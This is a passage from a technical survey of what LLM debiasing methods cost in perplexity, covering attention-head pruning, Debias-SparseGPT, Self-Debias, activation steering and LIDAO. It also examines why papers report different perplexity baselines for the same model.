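| Model | Perplexity | Cost | Change in bias | FASP cost | FASP change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 65.3 → 74.9 | +14.6% | −32.7% | +19.7% | −27.6% |
| GPT-2 | 43.6 → 52.1 | +19.5% | −36.6% | +33.4% | −32.8% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 35.6 → 41.9 | +17.6% | −39.6% | +32.6% | −44.6% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 17.4 → 18.5 | +6.5% | −34.5% | +11.3% | −22.1% |
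| GPT-J 6B | 11.7 → 13.2 | +12.6% | −40.8% | +13.1% | −35.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.78 → 7.22 | +6.5% | −21.0% | 0.0% | −14.5% |

Attention Pruning has lower perplexity and lower bias than FASP on four of the six models. On GPT-Neo 125M it has lower perplexity but higher bias, and on Llama 2 the reverse is true.

The comparison probably overstates how much FASP has to raise perplexity. Dasu and colleagues tried ten pruning rates for FASP and kept the one with the lowest bias, regardless of perplexity. A lower rate would probably have raised perplexity less. This choice may also be why FASP cuts GPT-2's bias by 33% here but by only 19.5% in Zayed and colleagues' paper. The difference in bias on GPT-2 is also uncertain, since the two scores, 0.255 and 0.270, each have a standard deviation of about 0.02. Those deviations come from generating text three times with the same heads off, so they don't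 measure how much the result would vary if the search were run again.

Perplexity rises least on GPT-Neo 1.3B and Llama 2, but the search could remove at most 5% of the heads in those models, compared with 10% in GPT-J and 20% in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. The smaller increases therefore don't show that larger models tolerate pruning better.

As with FASP, reducing gender bias also lowered the scores for other kinds of bias. Race, nationality, sexual orientation and age bias fell on all six models, and GPT-J's age score dropped by 65%. Some heads may contribute to several kinds of bias, but the same pattern would appear if pruning made the text less toxic overall.

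The method is expensive to set up. Collecting the training data took about 1,900 GPU-hours, and each new model needs its own data.

### Changing the weight between bias and perplexity

Dasu and colleagues also ran the search with only one of the two goals. Each entry below gives the perplexity cost, followed by the bias score:

| Model | Original bias | Perplexity only | Both goals | Bias only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
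| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 | −0.1%, 0.415 | +14.8%, 0.285 | +224%, 0.275 |
| GPT-2 | 0.402 | −0.1%, 0.415 | +19.5%, 0.233 | +85%, 0.245 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399 | +10.5%, 0.350 | +17.6%, 0.236 | 568,000 times baseline, 0.196 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.435 | +5.2%, 0.420 | +6.2%, 0.282 | +25%, 0.249 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.446 | +4.8%, 0.380 | +12.6%, 0.275 | +24%, 0.276 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.400 | −1.4%, 0.405 | +6.5%, 0.317 | +11%, 0.370 |

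On DistilGPT-2, dropping perplexity from the search lowers bias by only another 0.010 but raises the increase in perplexity from 15% to 224%. The same change makes GPT-Neo 125M unusable. Most of the available reduction in bias is therefore possible with a moderate increase in perplexity.

On Llama 2, searching for low bias alone left more bias than searching with both goals. Dasu and colleagues got this result repeatedly and could not explain it. The search relies only on predicted bias, so it may have found sets for which the prediction was wrong.

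Between these extremes, they varied $\epsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.7 on four models. Apart from some outliers, a higher weight on bias gave lower bias and higher perplexity. Both predictions are rescaled separately for each model, so a weight of 0.5 doesn't mean that the two goals matter equally in any general sense. The main results use 0.5 for four of the models, but 0.8 for GPT-2 and 0.88 for DistilGPT-2.

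### How much comes from losing heads at all?

Removing attention heads can raise perplexity even when the aim isn't to reduce bias. On GPT-Neo 125M, the search had to remove exactly 10% of the heads. The best set it found for perplexity alone raised perplexity by 10.5%, compared with 17.6% when the search also tried to reduce bias. By this measure, more than half of the 17.6% increase came from removing that many heads. The same calculation isn't possible for the other models, because the search could remove as few as two heads from them.

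A better search for which heads to remove can greatly reduce the damage from removing them. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) removes 10% of a model's heads with no fairness goal. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, spending more trials on the options that look best so far. On GPT-2, its two versions raised WikiText-2 perplexity by 1.3% and 2.1%. Removing heads at random raised it by 159% on average, with a standard deviation of 203 percentage points, and removing those with the smallest weights raised it by 862%. GPT-2 can therefore lose a tenth of its heads with little increase in perplexity, so most of the 19.5% increase from Attention Pruning probably comes from selecting heads for bias or from removing more than a tenth.

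Larger models also have redundant heads. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses WikiText-103 to select such heads in models including GPT-2 XL, and removing them keeps perplexity the same or improves it. Removing heads at random raises GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 10.08 to 146.82. But removing the selected heads also makes the models reproduce far fewer memorized passages from their training text, so heads can affect a model's behavior even when removing them leaves perplexity unchanged.

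Small differences in which heads are removed can greatly change the effect on perplexity. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* ranks BERT's heads by their sensitivity to gendered pronouns in two ways, and the two top-20 lists differ by at most five heads. Removing the heads on one list raises pseudo-perplexity by 11%, while removing those on the other raises it by 32% and reduces bias less.

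The same paper shows that the number of heads removed is, on its own, a poor guide to how much perplexity rises. Removing 20 heads raised GPT-2's perplexity by 35%, but raised DistilGPT-2's by 98% or 147%, depending on the ranking. DistilGPT-2 has half as many heads, so removing 20 takes out 28% of them, compared with 14% in GPT-2.

### Removing weights: Debias-SparseGPT

SparseGPT compresses a model by setting individual weights to zero. It runs sample text through the model, finds the weights in each layer whose removal would change that layer's output least, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. This kind of compression can make a model more biased.

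Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, try to prevent this. Their sample text consists of pairs of sentences from StereoSet, one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical. If $X_0$ and $X_1$ are a layer's inputs for the two sentences, $W$ its original weights and $\hat{W}$ the pruned ones, the method minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert WX_0 - \hat{W}X_0\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert WX_1 - \hat{W}X_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W(X_0 - X_1) - \hat{W}(X_0 - X_1)\rVert^2$$

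The first two terms preserve the layer's output for each sentence, as in SparseGPT. The third preserves the difference between the two outputs.

Suppose a hypothetical layer has two inputs, each with a weight of 1. The stereotypical sentence produces the inputs (2, 1) and the anti-stereotypical one (2, −1). Removing the first weight changes both outputs by 2, and the first two terms add up to 4. Removing the second weight changes both outputs by only 1, and the two terms add up to 1, so SparseGPT would remove the second weight. But only the second input differs between the sentences, so removing its weight also changes the difference between the outputs by 2, and the third term adds 4. This raises the total for the second weight to 5, while the total for the first stays at 4, so Debias-SparseGPT removes the first weight instead.

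So the method protects the weights that distinguish the two groups. Its objective rewards treating each pair as the original model did, including any bias already there. It can stop compression from adding bias, but the objective doesn't reward making the model fairer than the original.

Proskurina and colleagues tested nine models of about 4 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows their results when they removed one weight from every group of four. The compression cost compares ordinary SparseGPT with the original model, and the debiasing cost compares Debias-SparseGPT with ordinary SparseGPT. The last column is accuracy on UnQover, a set of questions such as which of two people is likely to fail a driving test. The text never contains enough information to answer, so the correct answer is always that it can't be determined.

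| Model | WikiText-2 perplexity: original, SparseGPT, Debias-SparseGPT | Compression cost | Debiasing cost | UnQover accuracy (%), same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.99, 8.17, 8.19 | +16.9% | +0.2% | 30.1, 35.6, 60.5 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 6.92, 7.66, 7.64 | +10.7% | −0.3% | 17.4, 17.8, 21.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.14, 7.92, 7.92 | +10.9% | 0.0% | 73.2, 70.6, 74.4 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 8.86, 9.75, 9.79 | +10.0% | +0.4% | 33.3, 23.0, 23.7 |
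| Mistral 7B | 7.20, 7.74, 7.69 | +7.5% | −0.6% | 35.6, 28.3, 29.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 11.14, 12.89, 12.98 | +15.7% | +0.7% | 39.9, 43.4, 48.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.09, 10.13, 10.03 | +0.4% | −1.0% | 74.0, 79.0, 79.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10.79, 11.71, 11.86 | +8.5% | +1.3% | 66.7, 61.8, 65.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 8.09, 8.72, 8.67 | +7.8% | −0.6% | 27.9, 17.7, 20.1 |

Nearly all of the increase in perplexity comes from compression. Debiasing changes perplexity by between −1.0% and +1.3%.

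The benefit is often small too. Debias-SparseGPT does better than SparseGPT on UnQover for all nine models, but four of them still do worse than they did before pruning. Llama's accuracy jumped to 60.5% when one weight was removed from each group of four, but it was only 34.9% when Proskurina and colleagues removed a quarter of the weights without that requirement, and 28.6% when they removed half. Guessing among the three answers would give 33.3%.

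The estimated perplexity increase from debiasing may also be slightly too low, because both methods used StereoSet as their sample text. StereoSet has only about 4,000 distinct tokens, and someone who just wanted to compress a model would probably choose more varied text. This matters most in the harshest setting, which removes two of every four weights. In that setting, SparseGPT raised Qwen 2.5's perplexity to 15.89, more than twice the original, but adding 256 ordinary chat dialogues to the sample text lowered it to 13.84. Part of the increase that appears to come from compression therefore comes from using text chosen for debiasing.

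In that harsh setting, with StereoSet alone, the debiasing step itself raised Qwen 2.5's perplexity by 1.8% and lowered its UnQover accuracy from 28.5% to 24.9%. With the dialogues added, Debias-SparseGPT had lower perplexity than SparseGPT (13.37 against 13.84) and higher accuracy (47.3% against 42.5%).

### Do the chosen heads carry bias?

Switching off parts of a model with little harm to its language modeling is only useful if those parts were responsible for the bias. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they are. It finds a small share of units in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B whose removal stops a classifier from detecting stereotypes in the models' internal vectors. Switching off the most influential units hardly changed the StereoSet language modeling score, but it also reduced bias very little.

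*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audits a different way of choosing heads, which comes from *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025). Han and colleagues ask a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, sometimes requesting a direct answer and sometimes step-by-step reasoning. They count an answer as unfair if it picks a group. They score how much each head contributes to the unfair and the fair answers, then switch off heads that rank highly only for the unfair ones. They report that this reduces unfairness by 49.4% for direct answers and 40.3% for step-by-step answers without making the model less useful.

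Alam repeated the procedure on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and first found that the head scores closely tracked answer length, with a correlation of −0.95 on Qwen. Unfair answers tend to be short, so the heads might have had more to do with length than with bias. Alam tested this by asking the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. Among the brief answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores, which ruled out that explanation.

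Prompt wording explained 64% of the variation across all answers. In 59 of 60 cases, the unfair label matched whether a brief answer named a social group. The scores could therefore reflect bias or just the mention of a group, and these data aren't enough to tell which.

Switching off the selected heads did not reduce unfairness either. The original formula was ambiguous, so Alam tested two readings of it, each of which selected ten heads per model. On Qwen, the share of unfair answers rose from 76% to 78% with one set of heads off and to 87% with the other. On Llama, it rose from 71% to 80% with one set off. It fell to 58% with the other, but Alam could not classify 31% of the answers in that test as fair or unfair and attributes the fall to broken output.

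Faulty text can easily be counted as fair. In an earlier test, switching off a random set of heads changed 19 of Qwen's answers from unfair to fair, but 14 of them contained faults such as repeated words. The apparent improvement disappeared when Alam excluded faulty answers. Results also varied widely between random sets. Ten sets were drawn for each model from the same layers as the selected heads. Across the usable sets, the share of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100% on Qwen and from 60% to 89% on Llama. Comparing a method with only one random set, which is common in this research, could therefore make almost any method look good or bad.

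Alam's audit is small, with 60 questions to select heads, compared with 2,516 in the original, and 80 to test them. Both models ran in compressed 4-bit form, and one person checked the automatic labels and agreed with them 87% of the time. The original paper leaves some details open, so someone who interpreted them differently might select better heads.

Alam did not test FASP or Attention Pruning. Both methods choose heads by measuring how bias changes when heads are switched off, so the confusion between bias and group names does not directly apply to them. The problem of broken text still applies, because their bias scores come from generated continuations and their perplexities from Wikipedia articles, and neither measure checks whether the continuations still make sense. Dasu and colleagues note that meaningless text has low bias by default, and give this as a reason to predict perplexity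 as accurately as possible.

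## What does it cost to correct a model while it generates text?

Correcting a model's probabilities as it generates text has raised perplexity on WikiText-2 by from under 1% to about 50%. These methods don't change the weights, so the correction is easy to strengthen, weaken or turn off. But most of them act at every token, including the many that have nothing to do with bias.

### How Self-Debias works

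Self-Debias uses what a model has already learned about biased text to steer it away from such text. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, run the model twice at each step. The first run gets the text so far, $x$. The second gets the same text after a prompt such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:". The method then compares the two probabilities of every possible next token $w$:

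$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{prompt}, x)$$

A negative difference means that the biased prompt made the token more likely. Self-Debias multiplies the token's ordinary probability by a factor

$$\alpha(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta(w) \ge 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta(w)} & \text{if } \Delta(w) < 0 \end{cases}$$

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

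Suppose a text begins "The woman worked as a" and there are only three candidates, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Ordinary | With biased prompt | Corrected, λ = 10 | Corrected, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.269 | 0.010 |
| doctor | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.439 | 0.594 |
| writer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.292 | 0.396 |

The biased prompt raised only the probability of "nurse", by 0.10. At λ = 10, the factor for "nurse" is $e^{-1}$, or 0.368, which reduces 0.50 to 0.184. The three values then add up to 0.684, and dividing each by that sum gives the fourth column. "Doctor" stays 1.5 times as likely as "writer" at both strengths because the correction doesn't change the ratio between tokens it doesn't penalize.

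At λ = 50 the formula gives a factor of 0.0067, but Schick and colleagues never let it fall below 0.01. Without this floor, some factors became so small that the computer rounded the probability to zero, and perplexity is infinite if even one token in the text has probability zero. The floor also keeps any token's log-loss from rising by more than ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

### The original results

Schick and colleagues tested three strengths on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. They gave the model 1,225 prompts to continue, chosen to provoke toxic text, and used an automatic classifier to flag six problems, including threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. The last column gives the average share of continuations flagged for each problem.

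| Strength | WikiText-2 perplexity | Cost | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 17.5 | – | 39.4% |
| λ = 10 | 17.6 | +0.6% | 28.8% |
| λ = 50 | 19.2 | +9.7% | 20.8% |
| λ = 100 | 21.4 | +22.3% | 17.6% |

The weakest correction removes by far the most flagged text relative to the loss it adds. It reduces flagged text by 10.6 points and raises the loss by less than 0.01 nats per token. Increasing the correction strength from 50 to 100 removes another 3.2 points but adds about 0.11 nats per token.

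RoBERTa shows the same pattern on social stereotypes. With λ = 50, its pseudo-perplexity on the first tenth of WikiText-2 rose 13%, from 8.6 to 9.7, and its CrowS-Pairs score fell from 65.5 to 58.8. With λ = 10, pseudo-perplexity rose only 2%, to 8.8, and the score fell to 61.7. The smaller λ achieved more than half of the improvement with about a fifth of the increase in pseudo-perplexity.

The correction did not help with every kind of bias. At λ = 50, RoBERTa's score for sexual orientation worsened from 64.3 to 67.9, and BERT's from 67.9 to 77.4. Schick and colleagues point out that some sentence pairs in this category insult both groups, for example by calling gay men untrustworthy in one sentence and straight men untrustworthy in the other. The biased prompt makes both sentences more likely, so the method can't distinguish the stereotype from the other sentence.

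Human raters did not notice any loss of quality. Three people judged each continuation of 100 prompts, and they found 87.0% of the continuations fluent at λ = 100, compared with 83.3% for the unmodified model. This is consistent with the 22% rise in perplexity, because fluent text requires only one good next word at each step, while perplexity depends on the probability the model gives to the word that the Wikipedia article's author chose.

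### Why harmless text changes too

An added prompt changes a model's predictions for many reasons besides bias. For example, a sentence about discrimination makes an argument or an insult more likely to follow, and an encyclopedia article about a coin less likely. The probabilities add up to 1 with or without the prompt, so if the prompt makes some tokens less likely, it must make others more likely. Self-Debias penalizes every token that becomes more likely, even in a text that mentions no people.

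Suppose a model gives "in" a probability of 0.40 after "a coin struck", and 0.42 with the biased prompt. At λ = 50, this harmless difference cuts the probability of "in" to 0.20 and adds 0.71 nats to the loss on that word. At λ = 10, the probability falls only to 0.35, which adds 0.12 nats.

The formula also depends on the difference between the two probabilities rather than their ratio, so it penalizes common words most. If the biased prompt makes a slur ten times more likely, from 0.0001 to 0.001, the difference is so small that even λ = 50 lowers the slur's probability by only about 4%.

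RoBERTa's results suggest that much of the increase in perplexity is of this harmless kind. Its pseudo-perplexity of 9.7 is an average over nine prompts, each naming a different type of bias, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. If the increase came mainly from passages about the group in question, the prompts for age and religion should give different figures. BERT's increase was also almost identical for gender, race and religion in Meade and colleagues' survey. Schick and colleagues say their own method often filters out harmless words too aggressively.

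### Two small models instead of a prompt

A pair of small models can supply the correction instead. Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, train one small model on stereotypical sentences from Reddit (the anti-expert) and another on anti-stereotypical versions (the expert). The corrected probability of each token is

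$$\tilde{p}(w) \propto p(w)\left(\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(w)}{p_{\text{anti-expert}}(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is now the strength of the correction. With $\alpha = 1$, the value they chose, a token that the expert considers twice as likely as the anti-expert does gets twice the weight.

They compared this with three alternatives. The first replaces the expert with an untrained copy of the small model, the second fine-tunes the large model directly, and the third, Trigger, puts a specially chosen string of tokens in front of the input. The two scores in the table are for StereoSet's gender items.

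| Model | Method | WikiText-2 perplexity | Cost | Stereotype score | Language modeling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | None (baseline) | 19.10 | – | 65.58 | 93.58 |
| | Expert and anti-expert | 20.12 | +5.3% | 63.12 | 92.40 |
| | Anti-expert only | 27.06 | +41.7% | 65.44 | 90.60 |
| | Fine-tuning | 27.12 | +42.0% | 62.45 | 93.05 |
| | Trigger | 19.38 | +1.5% | 59.32 | 87.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (baseline) | 10.36 | – | 67.30 | 94.92 |
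| | Expert and anti-expert | 11.03 | +6.5% | 62.39 | 92.84 |
| | Anti-expert only | 15.63 | +50.9% | 62.00 | 83.83 |
| | Fine-tuning | 11.00 | +6.2% | 62.89 | 94.62 |

The expert seems to matter mainly because it cancels out the style of the training text. Both small models learn to imitate Reddit, so the ratio between them mostly reflects stereotypes. If an untrained copy replaces the expert, the ratio also includes everything else the anti-expert learned from Reddit, and the correction disturbs many more predictions.

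Fine-tuning raised GPT-2's perplexity far more than Llama's, but Tong and colleagues ran out of memory on Llama, so they trained only small added matrices for it. The gap fits the earlier pattern, in which full fine-tuning raised perplexity much more than parameter-efficient tuning did.

These increases in perplexity are hard to attribute to correcting one kind of bias. Tong and colleagues trained separate experts for gender, race and religion but measured perplexity only once. GPT-2's stereotype score for race fell from 61.44 to 50.10, a much larger improvement than for gender, and the table for race lists the same perplexity of 20.12.

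### Activation steering

Activation steering changes the model's internal state instead of its output probabilities. Researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, average the difference between the internal states, and add a multiple of that average to the internal state whenever the model runs. Steering makes the same addition at every position, even where the text is unrelated to the bias, whereas projection removes only what a vector already contains along some direction.

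*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies this to a bias about dialect. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models preferred to continue in Standard American English ("I'm going to stay in my room") rather than in African American English ("Imma stay in my room"). The study took 7,000 tweets in African American English, paired each with a machine translation into Standard English, and computed the average difference in each layer. It then used causal tracing to choose four layers per model and changed the state $h$ in each of them to

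$$h' = h + \beta\, w\, v$$

Here $v$ is the unit vector in the layer's dialect direction. The weight $w$ is larger for layers that matter more, and $\beta$ is the overall strength, which the study chose separately for each model.

The test text is 2,000 pairs of tweets and their Standard English translations, not WikiText. None of these pairs were used to choose the layers, directions or strength. Perplexity is measured on the second part of each tweet, given the first. The Standard English column gives the same measure for the translations, and the last column shows how often the model chose the matching continuation after a beginning in African American English.

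| Model | β | Standard English perplexity | Cost | Cost on African American English | Matching choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.6 | 26.7 → 27.9 | +4.5% | −13.3% | 39.3% → 58.3% |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.6 | 20.6 → 24.6 | +19.4% | −3.5% | 32.6% → 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.8 | 23.3 → 23.9 | +2.6% | −6.6% | 29.5% → 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.8 | 56.3 → 56.6 | +0.5% | −8.6% | 42.9% → 61.0% |
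| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.0 | 28.1 → 28.3 | +0.7% | −6.9% | 43.8% → 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 15.5 → 15.7 | +1.3% | −5.3% | 41.3% → 65.4% |

Raising the correction strength, β, increased perplexity much more for the two Phi models than for the other four. The study tested six strengths from 0.1 to 1.0 on a separate set of 1,000 pairs. Phi-4's perplexity on Standard English was 1.08 times the original at β = 0.6, 1.57 times at 0.8, and 1.70 times at 1.0. Phi-3's ratios at the same strengths were 1.23, 1.52, and 1.70. The ratio never exceeded 1.06 for the other four models.

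At β = 0.8 and above, the Phi models also predicted African American English worse than they did without steering, so the stronger steering was no longer just shifting them from one dialect to the other. The models probably differ partly because the added vector has a fixed length while the size of the internal states it is added to varies from model to model, so the same β steers some models more strongly than others.

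*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a similarly steep rise in perplexity on WikiText-2 itself, though for a different behavior, steering a model away from deception. With a direction for fabrication taken from the last token of the prompt, perplexity was 5.23 at a strength of 0.5, 7.28 at 1 and 13.85 at 1.5. With a direction taken from the response, it was 7.99, 48.17 and 276 at the same strengths, and the steering also worked less well. Random vectors left perplexity near the baseline, so the increase depends on the direction of the steering as well as its strength.

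Even small steering strengths can worsen perplexity. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) found that steering Llama 3 8B at a strength of 1 worsened perplexity on almost all topics, though it measured this on test questions rather than WikiText.

### Does the correction have to be constant?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *LIDAO* that many methods restrict a model more than fairness requires. They aim to break the link between the group that a text mentions and some property of the text, such as positive or negative sentiment. A method can do this by making every text positive or removing every sign of gender, but either approach rules out a great deal of ordinary writing.

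They prove that a weaker condition is enough to make group and sentiment statistically independent. Given the words before it, each new word may carry information about the group or about the sentiment, but not both. For example, "she" can reveal gender and a later "delicious" can reveal sentiment, as long as neither word shifts the odds of both.

The closest comparison is with UDDIA, an earlier method that tries to remove both kinds of information at every word. LIDAO uses the same estimates but, in its main version, reduces only whichever of the two is smaller at that point. These are the results for sentiment, where bias is the difference in average sentiment between texts about men and about women, multiplied by 100:

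| Model | Perplexity of generated text: original, UDDIA, LIDAO | Bias: original, UDDIA, LIDAO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 22.17, 32.32, 27.49 | 4.41, 2.77, 0.32 |
| OPT 7B | 23.62, 62.78, 40.16 | 0.98, 5.40, 0.03 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 27.40, 29.03, 30.87 | 6.39, 4.54, 2.96 |

Across three tasks and three models, LIDAO had lower perplexity than UDDIA in eight of nine cases, with Falcon on sentiment the exception. But the gains in fairness partly depend on whether the bias measure also counts the gender mentioned in the prompt. When Liu and colleagues included it, LIDAO raised OPT's sentiment bias from 1.04 to 2.96. An extended version, which takes the probabilities of gender words from a specially instructed copy of the model, lowered it to 0.83.

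These perplexities are GPT-2 XL's scores for text the models generated. Arif and colleagues' 39% also comes from generated text, so neither result is comparable to the WikiText figures. *BiasFilter* (2025), another method that works during generation, also measures perplexity on generated text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found that repetition can lower this kind of perplexity, and that the share of distinct words in a text tracked fluency more closely than perplexity did.

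UDDIA and LIDAO differed much less in human judgments than in perplexity. When OPT was constrained to generate text with equal regard for men and women, its perplexity was 66.39 with UDDIA and 42.06 with LIDAO. But two annotators, judging fluency and friendliness together, preferred LIDAO's text in 35.7% of pairs and UDDIA's in 32.9%.

LIDAO also adjusts the model at every step, even when the words are harmless, and chooses only which kind of information to reduce. Some newer methods first check whether a correction is needed. *FairSteer* (2025) trains a classifier to detect biased internal states, and *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) applies its full procedure only if a candidate word could plausibly carry bias. If such a check never triggered a correction on an article about coins, the model's perplexity on that article would not change, so any increase in perplexity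 on WikiText would depend largely on false alarms.

### Why is prompting hard to compare?

Telling a model to be fair changes its input, and perplexity depends on the input, so *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gives no perplexity for its prompting baselines. Researchers could put the instruction before a Wikipedia article and score only the article, but the result would depend on how they split the text.

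If an instruction adds 1 nat to the loss on each of the next 20 tokens and has no effect after that, it raises the average loss in a 1,000-token passage by 0.02 nats and perplexity by 2%. In a 100-token passage, the same instruction raises perplexity by 22%. The increase from a learned prefix could also depend on passage length if the prefix's effect fades with distance.

This kind of dilution may explain Trigger's odd results. Trigger raised GPT-2 medium's perplexity by only 1.5% but lowered the model's language modeling score by 6.6 points, more than any other method Tong and colleagues tried on it. StereoSet's sentences average about eight words, so every prediction comes soon after the added tokens. Tong and colleagues also found that Trigger lowered the probabilities of both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words.

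Self-Debias uses a prompt but avoids the problem, because it uses the prompt only to calculate the correction. The final probabilities still describe the next token of the original text. The prompt does take up part of the context window, so Schick and colleagues limited GPT-2 XL to 992 tokens at a time.

For ordinary prompting, accuracy on questions is often a more useful measure than perplexity. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* tests Llama 3.1 8B on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. Some questions lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct response is "unknown", and others include it. Prompting the model to reconsider its first answer raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 54.5% to 87.7%, but lowered it on the answerable ones from 91.2% to 73.0%.

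## Why do papers report such different costs for the same method?

In Meade and colleagues' survey, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) raised GPT-2 small's perplexity on WikiText-2 from 30.2 to 42.5. *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a rise from 25.2 to about 67 quadrillion for the same method and model.

Papers disagree partly because researchers get different perplexities for GPT-2 small even before debiasing it. Those differences come from the test procedure and are fairly easy to explain. The disagreement over INLP's effect on perplexity is much larger, and its cause is unknown.

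### Five baselines for one model

| Source | Perplexity | Part of WikiText-2 | Longest input | Overlap between inputs | Text preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 25.17 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, probably 512 tokens | Not stated |
| Xie and Lukasiewicz, gender | 29.67 | First 10% | 992 tokens | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meade and colleagues | 30.16 | 10% | 488 tokens | Not stated | Not stated |
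| Xie and Lukasiewicz, race and religion | 32.71 | First 10% | 640 tokens | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dasu and colleagues | 43.59 | Full test set | Not stated | Not stated | Probably separate short sequences |

The highest baseline perplexity is 73% above the lowest, a difference of 0.55 nats per token. INLP added 0.34 nats in the survey, so changing the test can change perplexity more than debiasing does.

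### How much earlier text the model sees

GPT-2 can read at most 1,024 tokens at once, so researchers have to cut the test set into blocks. The first token in a block has no text before it, and the next few have very little, which makes them hard to predict. Overlapping blocks avoid this problem. If each block starts 512 tokens after the previous one and researchers score only the new tokens, every token scored after the first block has at least 512 tokens before it in its block.

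Suppose a model's average loss is 4.0 nats on tokens with fewer than 100 tokens before them and 3.2 nats on all others. The same model then has a perplexity of about 24.5 with overlapping blocks, 26.5 with separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, 27.8 with separate blocks of 640, and 54.6 with separate blocks of 100 or fewer.

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* reports that GPT-2 large has a perplexity of 19.44 with separate blocks of 1,024 tokens and 16.44 with an overlap of 512, so removing the overlap raises perplexity by 18%. Liu and colleagues' baseline for GPT-2 large is 16.4447, which suggests they used this script and its overlap. Gupta and colleagues probably did too, since their baseline for GPT-2 small is also 25.17.

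Overlap probably explains most of the gap between the baselines near 25 and those near 30. An 18% increase would turn 25.17 into 29.8. For GPT-2 XL, Schick and colleagues used inputs of 992 tokens and report a perplexity of 17.5, which is also 18% above Liu and colleagues' 14.79.

Xie and Lukasiewicz's two baselines differ because they use different input lengths. The extra vectors they trained for race and religion take up positions in GPT-2's input, leaving room for only 640 tokens of text. Shortening the input from 992 to 640 tokens raised the unmodified model's perplexity by 10%.

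Meade and colleagues' baseline doesn't fit this explanation. Their inputs were even shorter, at 488 tokens, so their perplexity should have been above 32.71, but it was 30.16. Overlap between inputs, a different tenth of the text or different text preparation could account for this.

More context doesn't always help BERT either. Xie and Lukasiewicz give three pseudo-perplexities for the unmodified model on the same text:

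| Longest input | BERT pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 6.172 |
| 320 tokens | 4.899 |
| 480 tokens | 5.167 |

Going from 128 to 320 tokens lowers pseudo-perplexity by 21%, but going from 320 to 480 raises it by 5%. The paper doesn't explain the rise. Comparing a gender result with the race baseline would therefore show a 5% increase in pseudo-perplexity even without any debiasing.

Short inputs may also explain the highest GPT-2 baseline, 43.59. Dasu and colleagues describe the WikiText-2 validation set as 2,461 text sequences. The validation set has 217,646 tokens by WikiText's own count, so the sequences average about 88 tokens. If the researchers also split the test set this way and scored each sequence separately, GPT-2 would have had very little context for most predictions.

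A test with short contexts could also miss some of the damage from debiasing. For example, switching off an attention head that copies names from several hundred tokens earlier doesn't raise perplexity if the context doesn't extend that far back.

Small details of the script matter less. In *Guide*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a reader noticed that an early version divided the total loss by slightly the wrong number of tokens. The person who replied agreed and corrected another small error in the last block. The early version gave a perplexity of 16.53 with overlapping blocks, about 0.5% more than the current 16.44. That difference could obscure a 0.3% increase from debiasing if someone measured the baseline with one version and the debiased model with the other.

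### Counting words or tokens

Perplexity also depends on what the researcher counts. A model's total loss on a text is the same whether the researcher divides it by the number of tokens or the number of words, but the averages differ. If a text has $T$ tokens and $W$ words, then

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{word}} = \left(\text{PPL}_{\text{token}}\right)^{T/W}$$

With 1.3 tokens per word, a perplexity of 20 per token becomes 49.1 per word. The percentage increase also changes, since a rise from 20 to 22 per token is 10%, but the same rise per word is from 49.1 to 55.6, or 13%.

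Tokenization matters most when comparing models with different vocabularies. A tokenizer that splits words into more pieces spreads the same loss over more tokens, so perplexity per token falls even if the model predicts the text no better. Tokenization can't explain the differences among the GPT-2 baselines if all of them are measured per GPT-2 token, as they appear to be.

### A tenth of the text

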